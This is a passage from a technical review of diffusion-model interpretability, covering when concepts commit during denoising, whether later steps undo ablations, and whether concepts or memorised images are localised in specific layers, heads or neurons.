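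The full method in *Not All Steps Matter* makes the removal at each step proportional to the concept's energy and skips components that are inactive at that step. At 60% of peak energy, for example, it removes 60% of the active components' contribution. The method left nudity in 10.93% of cases, with a CLIP score of 31.37. The better image quality makes sense because the method removes less. The lower nudity rate is harder to explain, since Spectral Nullification already fully removes all of these components at every step.

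The two studies' results for style are compatible, although they seem opposed, because they measure different things. One measures the last moment at which a new style can take over when the prompt changes, and finds that styles lock in first. The other measures how long the prompt's style keeps affecting the attention output, and finds that the energy of styles lasts longest. A painting, for example, may need its broad areas of colour from the start and still receive brushstrokes near the end. Assigning style to a single step would therefore be misleading.

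In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) ablated whole attention heads to study prompts in which one concept crowds out another. For "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", Stable Diffusion draws the castle and usually leaves out the coaster. In 253 of 300 such prompts, certain low-resolution layers of version 1.4 already gave the most attention to the dominant concept's word at the first of 50 steps. The other concept's word lost attention within the next few steps.

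Jeong and Lee ablate a head by multiplying its attention scores by 0.00001 before the softmax. The head still has an output, but its attention is spread almost evenly over all the words. For 45.3% of the prompts in version 1.4 and 12.0% in version 2.1, they found at least one head that restored the balance when it alone was ablated throughout the run. Among prompts that make version 1.4 reproduce a memorised training image, 77.6% had at least one head whose ablation stopped the reproduction. Ablating two or three heads at once mostly made memorisation rarer, but for the crowded-out concepts in version 1.4 it mainly damaged the pictures. They conclude that memorisation depends on a few heads and dominance on many.

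They repeated the experiments with one, two and three heads, ablating them only from step 50 to step 40, which is roughly the first fifth of the run because the steps count down. The pattern was similar, so early ablation is enough to produce it. Late ablation might produce it too, but they did not ablate the same heads only in the later steps. The comparison in the table above includes a late-only test.

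### Why a sample commits within a narrow band

The single-pixel pictures also help to explain why timing matters so much. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed exactly this case, with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. In heavy noise, the sampler pulls every pixel towards 0, halfway between the two possible pictures. In light noise, 0 becomes unstable, like the top of a ridge, and the pixel moves towards −1 or +1. The change happens when the curvature at 0 vanishes:

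1/2 + (2a² − 1)/(1 − a²)² = 0

Multiplying out gives a⁴ + 2a² − 1 = 0, so a² = √2 − 1 and a ≈ 0.644. The pull towards 0 erases small disturbances before this point, and the pull towards the nearer picture erases them well after it. The process amplifies small disturbances near this point, so a small push can determine whether the result is −1 or +1. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the two outcomes are equally likely until one of them happens.

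A unit that adds the same small positive amount to the pixel at every timestep would still have a large effect on the finished picture near a = 0.644 and a small effect elsewhere. A time-dependent ACE therefore doesn't show that a unit's meaning changes, since it may only reflect when the picture was easy to influence.

Trained image models fit this account. Raya and Ambrogioni started generation from pure noise at later and later timesteps, skipping the earlier ones. On small images of digits, faces and objects, the FID stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting point and then worsened sharply, so the earliest steps had contributed little.

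In *Not All Steps Matter*, by contrast, the first five of 30 steps mattered most. One possible reason is the prompt, which favours some outcomes from the start. Another is the size of the pictures. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) considers data that fall into groups and asks how much noise you can add to a member of a group and still get back a member of that group by denoising. If you add a little noise to a brown cat, you might get back a brown cat. More noise gives a cat of any colour, and still more gives any animal. Ignoring smaller terms, the range of noise levels that returns "some cat" runs from the logarithm of the largest distance between a brown cat and any other cat to the logarithm of the smallest distance between a cat and anything else. If those distances are 20 and 60, the range has length ln(60/20) ≈ 1.1 in the theory's units of time. Larger pictures can differ in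 more pixels, so their groups lie further apart, and the choice between groups should happen at higher noise levels, which come earlier in denoising.

*Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that, for two round clusters of data, the width of the transition does not depend on the number of dimensions. For nested groups, Li and Chen prove that the sampler selects a broad group first, then successively narrower ones. Their proofs assume a perfect denoiser and data made of well-behaved clusters. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) notes that such transitions are hard to prove for complex data, so the evidence for photographs is experimental.

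### Noise level as level of abstraction

If a model chooses "animal" before "cat" and "cat" before "brown cat", each noise level corresponds to a level of abstraction. Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026) make this idea precise in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*. Adding noise blurs the distribution of training images, and the peaks of the blurred distribution act as prototypes. With little noise, almost every image has its own peak. As the noise increases, neighbouring peaks merge, for example first into types of shoe and then into footwear. To find the prototype for an image at level t, the researchers add noise to it and repeatedly move it towards higher probability, as indicated by the denoiser, until it stops moving. Tracking these merges across noise levels produces a tree.

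Wang and colleagues compared this tree with one from Cobweb, a 1980s model of how people form concepts. Such trees have what psychologists call a basic level, which people use by default, such as "dog" rather than "collie" or "animal". Wang and colleagues locate it where a prototype is most informative about its members. In their diffusion models of handwritten digits and of clothing, this was near t = 150. The prototypes there matched Cobweb's basic-level concepts far better than chance.

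On this view, a channel has no single correct label, because labels at different levels of abstraction can both be right. A channel might help to separate footwear from bags at one noise level and boots from sandals at a lower one. This remains a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues examined prototypes rather than channels. The value of 150 comes from simple 28 × 28 pixel images and probably doesn't carry over to Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues also point out that equal steps in t are not equal steps in abstraction, so a dissection at evenly spaced timesteps could sample one level many times and skip another.

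### Directions that work at every timestep

Some interventions work without any adjustment for time, which suggests that meanings don't change completely from step to step. Kwon and colleagues replaced each timestep's separate smile shift in the bottleneck with the average of those shifts and got almost the same smiles. Spectral Nullification picks its components once and removes them at all 30 steps, and this reduced nudity from 69.76% to 18.54%.

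The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the reduction came from the first ten steps. Using a direction at every step doesn't show that it is needed at every step. The components also take the text embedding as input, which stays fixed throughout the run, whereas the input of a convolutional channel changes. The smile shift is a better test, but it covers only the early part of the run.

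A direction could have a constant effect even if the roles of its channels change during the run. Suppose that raising channel A by 1 increases a smile by 0.9 early in the run and 0.1 later, while raising channel B by 1 increases it by 0.1 early and 0.9 later. Moving by (1, 1) then adds 1.0 at either time, but ablation would identify A as the smile channel early in the run and B later.

Measuring ACE(U, S) for several concepts at once could distinguish a change in a channel's meaning from a change in its influence. If a channel's effects on trees, grass and edges are 0.40, 0.10 and 0 early in the run and 0.04, 0.01 and 0 later, the proportions are the same and only its influence has fallen. If the later effects are 0, 0 and 0.20, its meaning has changed from trees and grass to edges. The same test on the smile direction and on the channels that contribute most to it would show whether the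 direction is more stable than those channels.

An effect of zero would still be ambiguous. The channel may carry the same information but no longer affect the finished image, or later steps may have restored what the ablation removed. It would therefore help to measure the effect on the predicted clean image at the step of the intervention as well as on the finished image.

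## Do later denoising steps undo an ablation?

An ablation can leave the finished picture unchanged even when the ablated units helped to draw it. Suppose a researcher switches off 20 tree units at one step, and the finished picture of a church still has its tree. The units may never have mattered. If they did, other units in the same run of the denoiser may have made up for the loss, or later steps may have turned a damaged tree back into a plausible one. If the prompt mentions a tree, the text also pushes the picture towards one at every remaining step. Each of these forms of self-correction needs a different control.

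### Compensation within one step

The U-Net's skip connections give a concept more than one path to the output, so if one part is ablated, another could compensate. The best measurements of such compensation come from language models, which have a different architecture, so they show that it can happen but not how much of it happens in a U-Net.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Its parts add vectors to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a part adds directly to the correct token's logit, apart from its influence on later parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

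self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across a million tokens, many heads in the model Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation. The model divides the running total by its size, so removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest shrinks the total and enlarges what remains. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

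Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all self-repair works roughly like this: later parts already oppose the signal before anyone removes it. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they set it to a series of strengths λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway to its value for the opposite statement, and −1 is that opposite value. Between 1 and −1, the contribution E of a later part followed a straight line:

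E = own + γλ

A part with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, whereas E would stay flat and then jump if counterweights were backups that switch on after damage. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies measured different things.

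The argument also applies to the way researchers switch units off. If a unit's activation is v, its strength is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the average of its activations for the two statements and Δ is the opposite statement's activation minus its own. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, setting v to zero gives λ = 0 and removes the difference exactly. For one with activations of 6 and 4, it gives λ = −5, far beyond the opposite value. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a reaction to an extreme input. Ahmad and colleagues tested only this task and a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line.

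A channel in a U-Net could have the same problem. If its average activation at some timestep is 6 with a tree and 4 without one, setting it to 4 would be a more natural ablation than setting it to zero. This would use a separate value for each timestep, as insertion does. U-Nets also contain normalisation layers, so zeroing one channel can rescale others.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair in language models to find backup parts. It removes the main parts, then looks for others that have become important. The same search could be run on a U-Net after removing its tree units. Image generators can also have several ways to draw an object, since almost half of the tree pixels in the GAN's church images remained after 20 units were removed, even though a GAN generates each image in a single pass.

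### How a change travels through the remaining steps

Even if nothing compensates within the step, the sampler still has to process the altered image. A DDIM step without fresh noise is a weighted sum of the current image and the predicted noise. Write a and b for the current weights of the clean image and the noise (√ᾱₜ and √(1 − ᾱₜ)), and a′ and b′ for the next ones. Then

x′ = (a′/a) · x + (b′ − a′b/a) · ε̂

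Now change x by a small amount δ. The predicted noise changes by about Jδ, where J is the derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input. The next image therefore changes by

δ′ = [a′/a + (b′ − a′b/a) · J] · δ

The bracket is the step's gain, G. An ablation at step s creates a change, and each later step multiplies it by its own gain, so the finished picture changes by

δ₀ = G₁ · G₂ · … · Gₛ₋₁ · δₛ₋₁

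The gains are matrices in a real model, but treating them as single numbers shows how quickly they compound. A change made at the first of 50 steps passes through 49 more. If the gain at each step is 0.95, about 8% of the change is left at the end (0.95⁴⁹), and if the gain is 1.05, the change grows about elevenfold. With only ten steps left, the same gains leave the change at about 60% or 163% of its original size, so later steps shrink or amplify a late ablation less.

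The gain depends on whether the denoiser predicts the change as noise or as part of the picture. If it predicts the change as noise, the predicted noise moves by δ/b and the gain is b′/b, which is below 1. If it predicts the change as part of the picture, the predicted noise stays the same and the gain is a′/a. For a = 0.8 and a′ = 0.9, these gains are 0.73 and 1.13. A change disappears completely if the denoiser predicts it as noise at every remaining step.

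The single-pixel pictures, which are either −1 or +1, show that gains can also lie outside this range. At the same step, a pixel at 0.8, nearly settled at +1, has a gain of about 0.80, while a pixel at 0, midway between the two values, has a gain of about 1.43. The sampler can therefore shrink a change to one pixel and enlarge the same change to another in the same step.

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, worked out the total effect for data with a Gaussian distribution and a perfect denoiser. If the images have variance v along some direction, a change made along it at noise level ᾱ reaches the finished picture multiplied by

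√(v / (1 − ᾱ + v·ᾱ))

The formula gives these values for an early and a late change:

| Variance of images along the direction | Early change (ᾱ = 0.1) | Late change (ᾱ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Images vary most in large-scale properties such as layout, so early changes to these survive and even grow, while early changes to fine detail mostly disappear. A change in a direction in which images never vary has no effect. Wang and Vastola found that the Gaussian solution describes the first phase of generation well in trained models, including Stable Diffusion. It is less accurate for later phases, when the sample settles into one of several distinct kinds of picture.

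In this account, later steps pull the picture towards likely images, not necessarily back to the original. A church without a tree is a likely image, so an ablation that removes the whole tree should last. If it leaves half a tree, which is unlikely, the sampler might complete the tree or remove the rest.

### Do changes grow or shrink in practice?

Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, derived the same recursion to study errors in models that run faster because they round their numbers or reuse old activations. Such a model predicts slightly wrong noise at every step, as a model does when a unit stays off for the whole run. They measured the largest factor by which each step could stretch any small change, averaged over 100 generated images from a model trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The factor was above 1 across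 the timesteps, and they conclude that errors can accumulate exponentially. (Their published sum multiplies each error by the gains of the earlier steps, but their own recursion implies the later ones.)

This measurement is weaker evidence about ablation than it looks. The direction that one step stretches most may shrink at the next, and an ablation may change the image in some other direction. Also, if the denoiser treats a change as part of the picture, each step multiplies that change by a′/a, where a and a′ are the clean image's weights before and after the step. This factor is above 1 because the weight rises, even when the change to the clean picture stays the same size. For example, a change of 0.08 in the noisy image at a = 0.8 and one of 0.09 at a′ = 0.9 both correspond to a change of 0.1 in the clean picture.

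Samplers that add fresh noise behave differently from deterministic ones. *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares upper limits on the distance between generated images and real ones. The limit for deterministic sampling includes all the error accumulated so far, while the limit for sampling with fresh noise multiplies that error by a factor below 1 but adds a larger new error at each step. The proof compares two runs that start from different images. Random noise can bring both runs to the same image, after which they stay identical if they receive the same noise.

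Xu and colleagues built a sampler on this result. It denoises deterministically to a low noise level, adds a large amount of noise, denoises again, and repeats the cycle K times. If each cycle reduces the old error by a fraction c, K cycles leave (1 − c)ᴷ of it in the limit. With c = 0.3, four cycles would leave about 24%. On CIFAR-10, the sampler matched the quality of the best earlier noisy samplers in a tenth of the steps.

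These limits describe whole collections of images. If half of a model's churches normally have trees, the noise should move the collection back towards half, but a particular church could lose a tree it had before or gain one. The old error also shrinks only if the units are turned back on, because units that stay off throughout the run add a new change at every step.

Other work on continuous models suggests the same. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) examined points midway between two kinds of image, where changes grow in one direction and shrink in another. Adding noise helped samples leave that region, so fewer finished images mixed the two kinds. *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (Roy, Rinaldo and Sarkar, 2026) illustrates a similar correction for rectified flow, the variant used in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only on simple simulated data. Noise may also weaken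 erasure. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that an erased concept can reappear under noisy sampling if the model retains traces of it.

Discrete diffusion models replace symbols, such as text tokens, instead of subtracting noise from continuous values. Yuan, Jeong and Aghazadeh (2026), in *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion*, found that nearly deterministic sampling accumulates errors in these models too and that randomness can reduce them. But the gains derived above do not apply here, because a symbol cannot change by a small amount. In this field, "self-correction" can also mean a model revising tokens it has already chosen, as in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026).

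### Text at every step

A prompt can bring an ablated object back even when the image is plausible without it. If an ablation removes a tree from a picture of a church, the result may look complete, but cross-attention still feeds the word "tree" from the prompt into the next denoising step.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens this push. The predicted clean image depends linearly on the predicted noise, so the guidance formula applies to it as well. Suppose a pixel should be 1 where there is a tree and 0 where there is none, and that after the ablation the denoiser predicts 0.3 with the prompt and 0.1 with the empty prompt. Guidance with w = 4 raises the prediction from 0.3 to 5 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.1, slightly above the value for a tree. A unit that looks important at a low guidance weight could therefore look unimportant at a high one.

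The text can restore an ablated object only while the picture can still change. Sammani and colleagues measured this indirectly with prompt-switching experiments, since adding a concept partway through a run is much like restoring one that an ablation removed. In a Stable Diffusion example from *SPARE* (2026), changing "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps no longer changed the colour. *SPARE* also reports that a word's attention maps became sparser as denoising went on, which suggests that the text mainly affects local details in the late steps.

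An object may also survive a late ablation because its shape is already in the noisy image, whatever the prompt says by then.

### A test that separates these cases

Comparing two measurements of the same units and steps can show where an ablation's effect disappears. In the fixed-trajectory measurement, the researcher generates a picture normally and saves the noisy image at every step. They then rerun the denoiser on each saved image with the units off and record the change eₜ in the predicted noise. Because each rerun starts from an image saved during the normal run, no change carries over from one step to the next. In the free-trajectory measurement, the researcher generates the picture again from the same starting noise with the units off during the chosen steps, and the resulting changes carry into later steps.

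The fixed-trajectory measurement also gives the change in the predicted clean image at each step, which is −sₜ · eₜ, where s is again the ratio of the noise weight to the image weight. It would be misleading to compare this directly with the change in the finished picture. Because the two terms of a DDIM update nearly cancel, a single step passes on only part of the change. If later steps did not respond at all, the finished picture would change by

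D = −Σ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) · eₜ

where the sum runs over the steps with the units off. The difference between D and the actual change in the free run is the response of the later steps.

In the earlier single-step example, an ablation changed the predicted noise by 0.3 while s fell from 1.33 to 0.75. The predicted clean value dropped by 0.4, but the change passed on to later steps, D, is only −0.175. If the finished pixel drops by 0.05, later steps have restored about 70% of that loss, and if it drops by 0.4, they have more than doubled it. A researcher who compared the finished pixel with the 0.4 drop would infer self-correction even if no later step had responded. Using D for the comparison matters more when the steps are small, because each step then passes on a smaller share of the change.

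The researcher can measure trees instead of pixel values by adding D to the finished picture and counting the tree pixels in the result. In Stable Diffusion, the researcher has to add D before the autoencoder's decoder runs. A large D could produce an unnatural picture that the segmentation network mislabels, so a small D is safer to interpret.

| Fixed-trajectory result | Free-trajectory result | Likely explanation |
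|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | The units don't matter at these steps, or other parts compensate within the step |
| Effect | Much smaller effect than D implies | Later steps or the text restored the concept |
| Effect | Much larger effect than D implies | Later steps amplified the change |

If neither measurement shows an effect, ablating likely backup units along with the original ones can reveal compensation within the step. If the effect disappears only in the free run, switching to a neutral prompt after the ablation can separate the text's influence from the others. The comparison run without the ablation must switch prompts at the same step. If the tree stays absent only under the neutral prompt, the original prompt was restoring it.

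*On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction for a model's own errors, separating the modular error of one denoising step from the cumulative error of all the steps so far. According to *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026), Li and van der Schaar estimated the cumulative error over 1,000 steps and found that it was stable early on but grew rapidly near the end. They compared collections of images, so the result does not show how one altered image develops.

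Nobody appears to have run both measurements on U-Net units. The closest experiment is in *ReState*, where Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove objects from photographs using models that generate in four steps. They added noise to a photograph and, at a single step, either stopped self-attention from reading the object's region or moved the predicted clean image in that region by a matching amount towards background found elsewhere in the photograph. They then let sampling continue without further intervention and measured the effect on the finished picture.

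At the first step, directly changing the predicted image had a larger final effect than changing attention in all four models Lee and colleagues tested. In the two Turbo models, the attention change had no statistically significant final effect. The two changes were matched in size, so the difference must come from their content and how later steps responded to it. The main tests used an empty prompt and no guidance, which rules out text as the reason. However, sampling began from a noised photograph that contained the object, and after each step the area outside the mask was reset to match the photograph. Both choices could affect how the object returns. The experiment also covers whole attention layers and direct image changes, and four-step models leave little time for later correction.

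### What a null result can show

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes this from a test of sufficiency, in which a researcher copies activations from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't. Suppose two sets of units can each draw a tree. Ablating either set alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the tree. Copying either set's activations into a run without a tree would add a tree. The separate ablations correctly show that neither set is necessary, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that neither set draws trees.

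The length of the ablation also matters, because units that are off for only part of the run can produce the tree once they are back on. If they are off for the whole run and the tree still appears, other parts of the model must be able to produce it. Switching off those units is then not enough to erase the concept under the tested conditions, though the units may still help produce trees in an ordinary run.

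Testing too few images can also hide a real effect. If 80% of pictures normally contain a tree, the share in 100 independent images varies by about four percentage points by chance, so a real drop of three points would be easy to miss. Using the same starting noise with and without the ablation makes small effects easier to detect. The strongest evidence that a unit has no role in drawing trees would be a fixed-trajectory effect that is near zero at every timestep when treeless activations replace the unit's own, and that stays near zero when likely backups are also turned off.

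## Do these experiments show where a concept is stored?

If ablating 20 units removes a tree, the model needed those units to draw it in that run. But a unit can be necessary without holding any information about trees. It might only pass the word "tree" on to layers that turn it into branches and leaves. Researchers often go further than the ablation result and conclude that the units hold the concept, as in CAD's hypothesis that a few weights do. This is a claim of localisation, meaning that the concept depends on a small, identifiable part of the network.

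### Restoring one layer at a time

Causal tracing damages the input and then repairs one part of the network, to see whether the lost concept returns. The method comes from language models. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. With random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher runs the model on the noisy input again, but overwrites the activations at one place with those from the clean run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

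tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If the restored run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.46, the effect is 0.459/0.922, or about 0.5.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted this to Stable Diffusion. For a caption such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the embedding of the artist's name, so that the picture lost the style. They then regenerated the picture while copying one U-Net layer's activations from the clean run at every timestep. The CLIP score between the new picture and the original caption measured how much of the style had returned. To decide what score would count as evidence that a layer was causal, they had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute.

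No single layer of the U-Net's 70 held everything. Many layers could restore a concept, more of them in the decoder than elsewhere, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, although the text enters the U-Net through them.

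In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, could restore the concept. This was true for all four attributes.

Both findings may partly reflect the method. The copied U-Net activations come from a run in which the Van Gogh picture was already taking shape, so from the middle of the run onwards they contain information about the picture as well as the caption. A layer that restores the style may do so because its activations include part of that picture. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the whole text embedding, and some layers could still restore the original image almost on their own. In the text encoder, the first self-attention layer comes directly after the damaged embedding. Later tokens take information from the subject's token in every block that follows, so an early repair affects more blocks than a late one.

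As a second test, Basu and colleagues applied a closed-form edit, with the same kind of formula as TIME, to the output matrix of that first self-attention layer. The edit removed styles and objects and updated facts in under a second. When it updated the president of the United States, the CLIP score for the old president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in the other eleven self-attention layers left the concepts in place.

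### Which layers read the word?

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single location again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5, a different kind of encoder. They conclude that it arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. Tracing results in the U-Net also varied. In SDXL only about 5% of the layers could restore a concept, and in DeepFloyd no layer did so strongly.

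The LocoGen method gives different cross-attention layers different prompts. Most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive a version without the artist. If the style disappears from the picture, those few layers control it. LocoGen slides this window of adjacent layers through the network, generates pictures at each position and finds the largest drop in the CLIP score for the original prompt. It repeats the search with wider windows until the drop passes a threshold. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search short, since SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers allow 66 windows of five but over 12 million sets of five. However, it could miss a concept whose controlling layers are far apart.

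In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled both objects and facts. In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style and facts, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five raters compared 132 pairs of pictures with and without the intervention, and confirmed in 92.6% of their judgements that the attribute had changed. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president.

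Cross-attention layers control style, although tracing found most of them unimportant. These results are compatible because the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether one layer is enough to bring the style back while the rest of the network works from a damaged prompt. LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers lose the artist's name and the others keep it. One layer can be too little to restore a style even if the style depends on it. LocoGen also only finds where the model reads "Van Gogh", and other layers may hold whatever turns the name into brushstrokes.

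LocoEdit then applies a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices of only the controlling layers. Basu and colleagues report that this works better than editing all the cross-attention layers. LocoEdit removed objects and styles and updated facts in every model except DeepFloyd, though its effect on style was smaller in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. DeepFloyd also had controlling layers, but the edit changes only how they respond to the subject's last token, and DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, also puts information about the subject into later tokens. An edit to the right layers can therefore still fail because of how it is made.

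In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they narrowed the search further, to single outputs of the key and value matrices. They ranked the outputs by how much their activity differed between prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the top 50 or 100 of 1,280. The style faded, more so with 100, but the pictures also got worse.

### Editing success as evidence of location

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J with ROME, a method that replaces one fact through a rank-one weight change, much like the GAN rule edit. ROME edits layer 6, which was chosen because of tracing results averaged over many facts. Across individual facts, the tracing effect at that layer correlated slightly negatively with edit success (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

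They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7%, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost completely (above 96%) at every layer they tested except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's failure. Tracing still didn't show where edits would work, because they worked at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results were related to success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

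Image models show a similar mismatch. TIME and UCE successfully edit the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion, even though the 2023 tracing study found little of importance there.

Comparing the text encoder's first self-attention layer with the other eleven gives better evidence than a single successful edit, because the same edit fails in the other eleven. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how even such a comparison can mislead. The paper studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to their outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this edit at 16 random heads, and it worked much less well.

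They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, the trained edit did about as well as fine-tuning the whole network, and at random heads it was often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none of these had stood out in the original selection. The first comparison had shown only that a simple edit suits some heads better than others. The same could be true of the text encoder, where a trained edit might remove Van Gogh at layer 5 as well as at the first layer.

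The same caution applies to concept sliders, which are also trained edits. Ablation adds no new content, so a successful ablation is stronger evidence of where a concept is stored. However, searching for the best units to ablate allows some of the same freedom to find an edit that works.

### Removing a memorised picture

Concepts such as "church" are hard to test because it is unclear what counts as removing one. Memorised training images avoid this problem because a copy-detection network can measure how closely an output matches the original. For some captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a near-exact copy of one training image whatever the starting noise.

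In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for copying. A neuron here is one output of a cross-attention value matrix, so it is a unit in the dissection sense. They searched the seven value layers in the U-Net's encoder and middle block, because blocking later value layers hardly affected copying.

Their method, NeMo, needs a quick way to detect copying without generating whole pictures. It runs only the first denoising step from several starting noises and compares the predictions. For a memorised caption, the model heads towards the same picture each time, so the changes it makes to the noise look alike. NeMo then scores how unusual each neuron's activation a is for this caption:

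z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over ordinary captions. It switches off every neuron whose z is above 5 or below −5, and lowers this threshold until the predictions are no more alike than for ordinary captions. If necessary, it also adds the most active neurons in each layer. Finally it switches the candidates back on, first by layer and then singly, and keeps only those whose return revives the copying.

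For exact copies, a median of four neurons were left, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80. The pictures still matched their captions almost as well as before. For captions that reproduce only a template, such as the same phone case with different patterns, the median was 21 neurons, and about a third of these captions needed 50 or more.

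The random control shows that these neurons matter, but it is much less plausible that they contain the pictures. Each neuron has 768 incoming weights, while even the compressed version of one Stable Diffusion image has 16,384 numbers. Two neurons in the first layer accounted for 17% of the exactly copied captions, one for pictures of people and the other for many different podcast covers. That looks more like a response to a type of caption than a record of each cover. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

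### Other routes to the same picture

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, whose team includes several members of the NeMo group, asked whether the pictures had really gone. They tested NeMo and an earlier pruning method by Chavhan and colleagues, which scores weights much as ConceptPrune does. After each kind of pruning, they gave the model text inputs other than the original caption. A picture counted as memorised if at least one of ten attempts reproduced it closely:

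| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reproduced from the original caption (%) | Reproduced from other inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| After pruning by Chavhan and colleagues | 0 | 72 |

An input could carry the picture itself instead of drawing it out of the model. To check this, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried the same kind of input for training pictures that the model had not memorised, and it reproduced none of them. The check depends on limiting the effort put into finding an input, because with over ten times as much effort, such inputs can reproduce arbitrary pictures too. Within that limit, the difference between memorised and other pictures was large.

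They then tested whether the different inputs used the same part of the network. For one memorised picture, they took 100 inputs that all produced it and compared the activations at the first denoising step, from the same starting noise. The activations differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised pictures. The pruning methods also chose different weights depending on the input. The sets of weights chosen by Chavhan and colleagues' method had an overlap (IoU) below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, the overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons, and above 0.8 in the others. However, NeMo usually found no neurons in three of the seven layers, and two empty sets counted as perfect agreement.

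Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that the locality of memorisation is an illusion, and that removing an image requires changes throughout the model. After they fine-tuned all the weights to produce images similar but not identical to the memorised ones, the model could still reproduce only 2% of the memorised images, with no loss of general quality. Fine-tuning with LoRA did not work. These results support their practical advice more than their claim about storage. Changing every weight would also remove an image stored in one place, and LoRA restricts the rank of a change rather than its location.

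### A few attention heads

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* takes the side of localisation again. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared each cross-attention head's map A for the caption with its map for the empty prompt:

S = 1 − cos(A_caption, A_empty)

A score near 0 means the caption hardly changes where the head attends. For memorised captions, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers had unusually high scores, and these were largely the same heads at most timesteps. For ordinary captions, the scores were more even.

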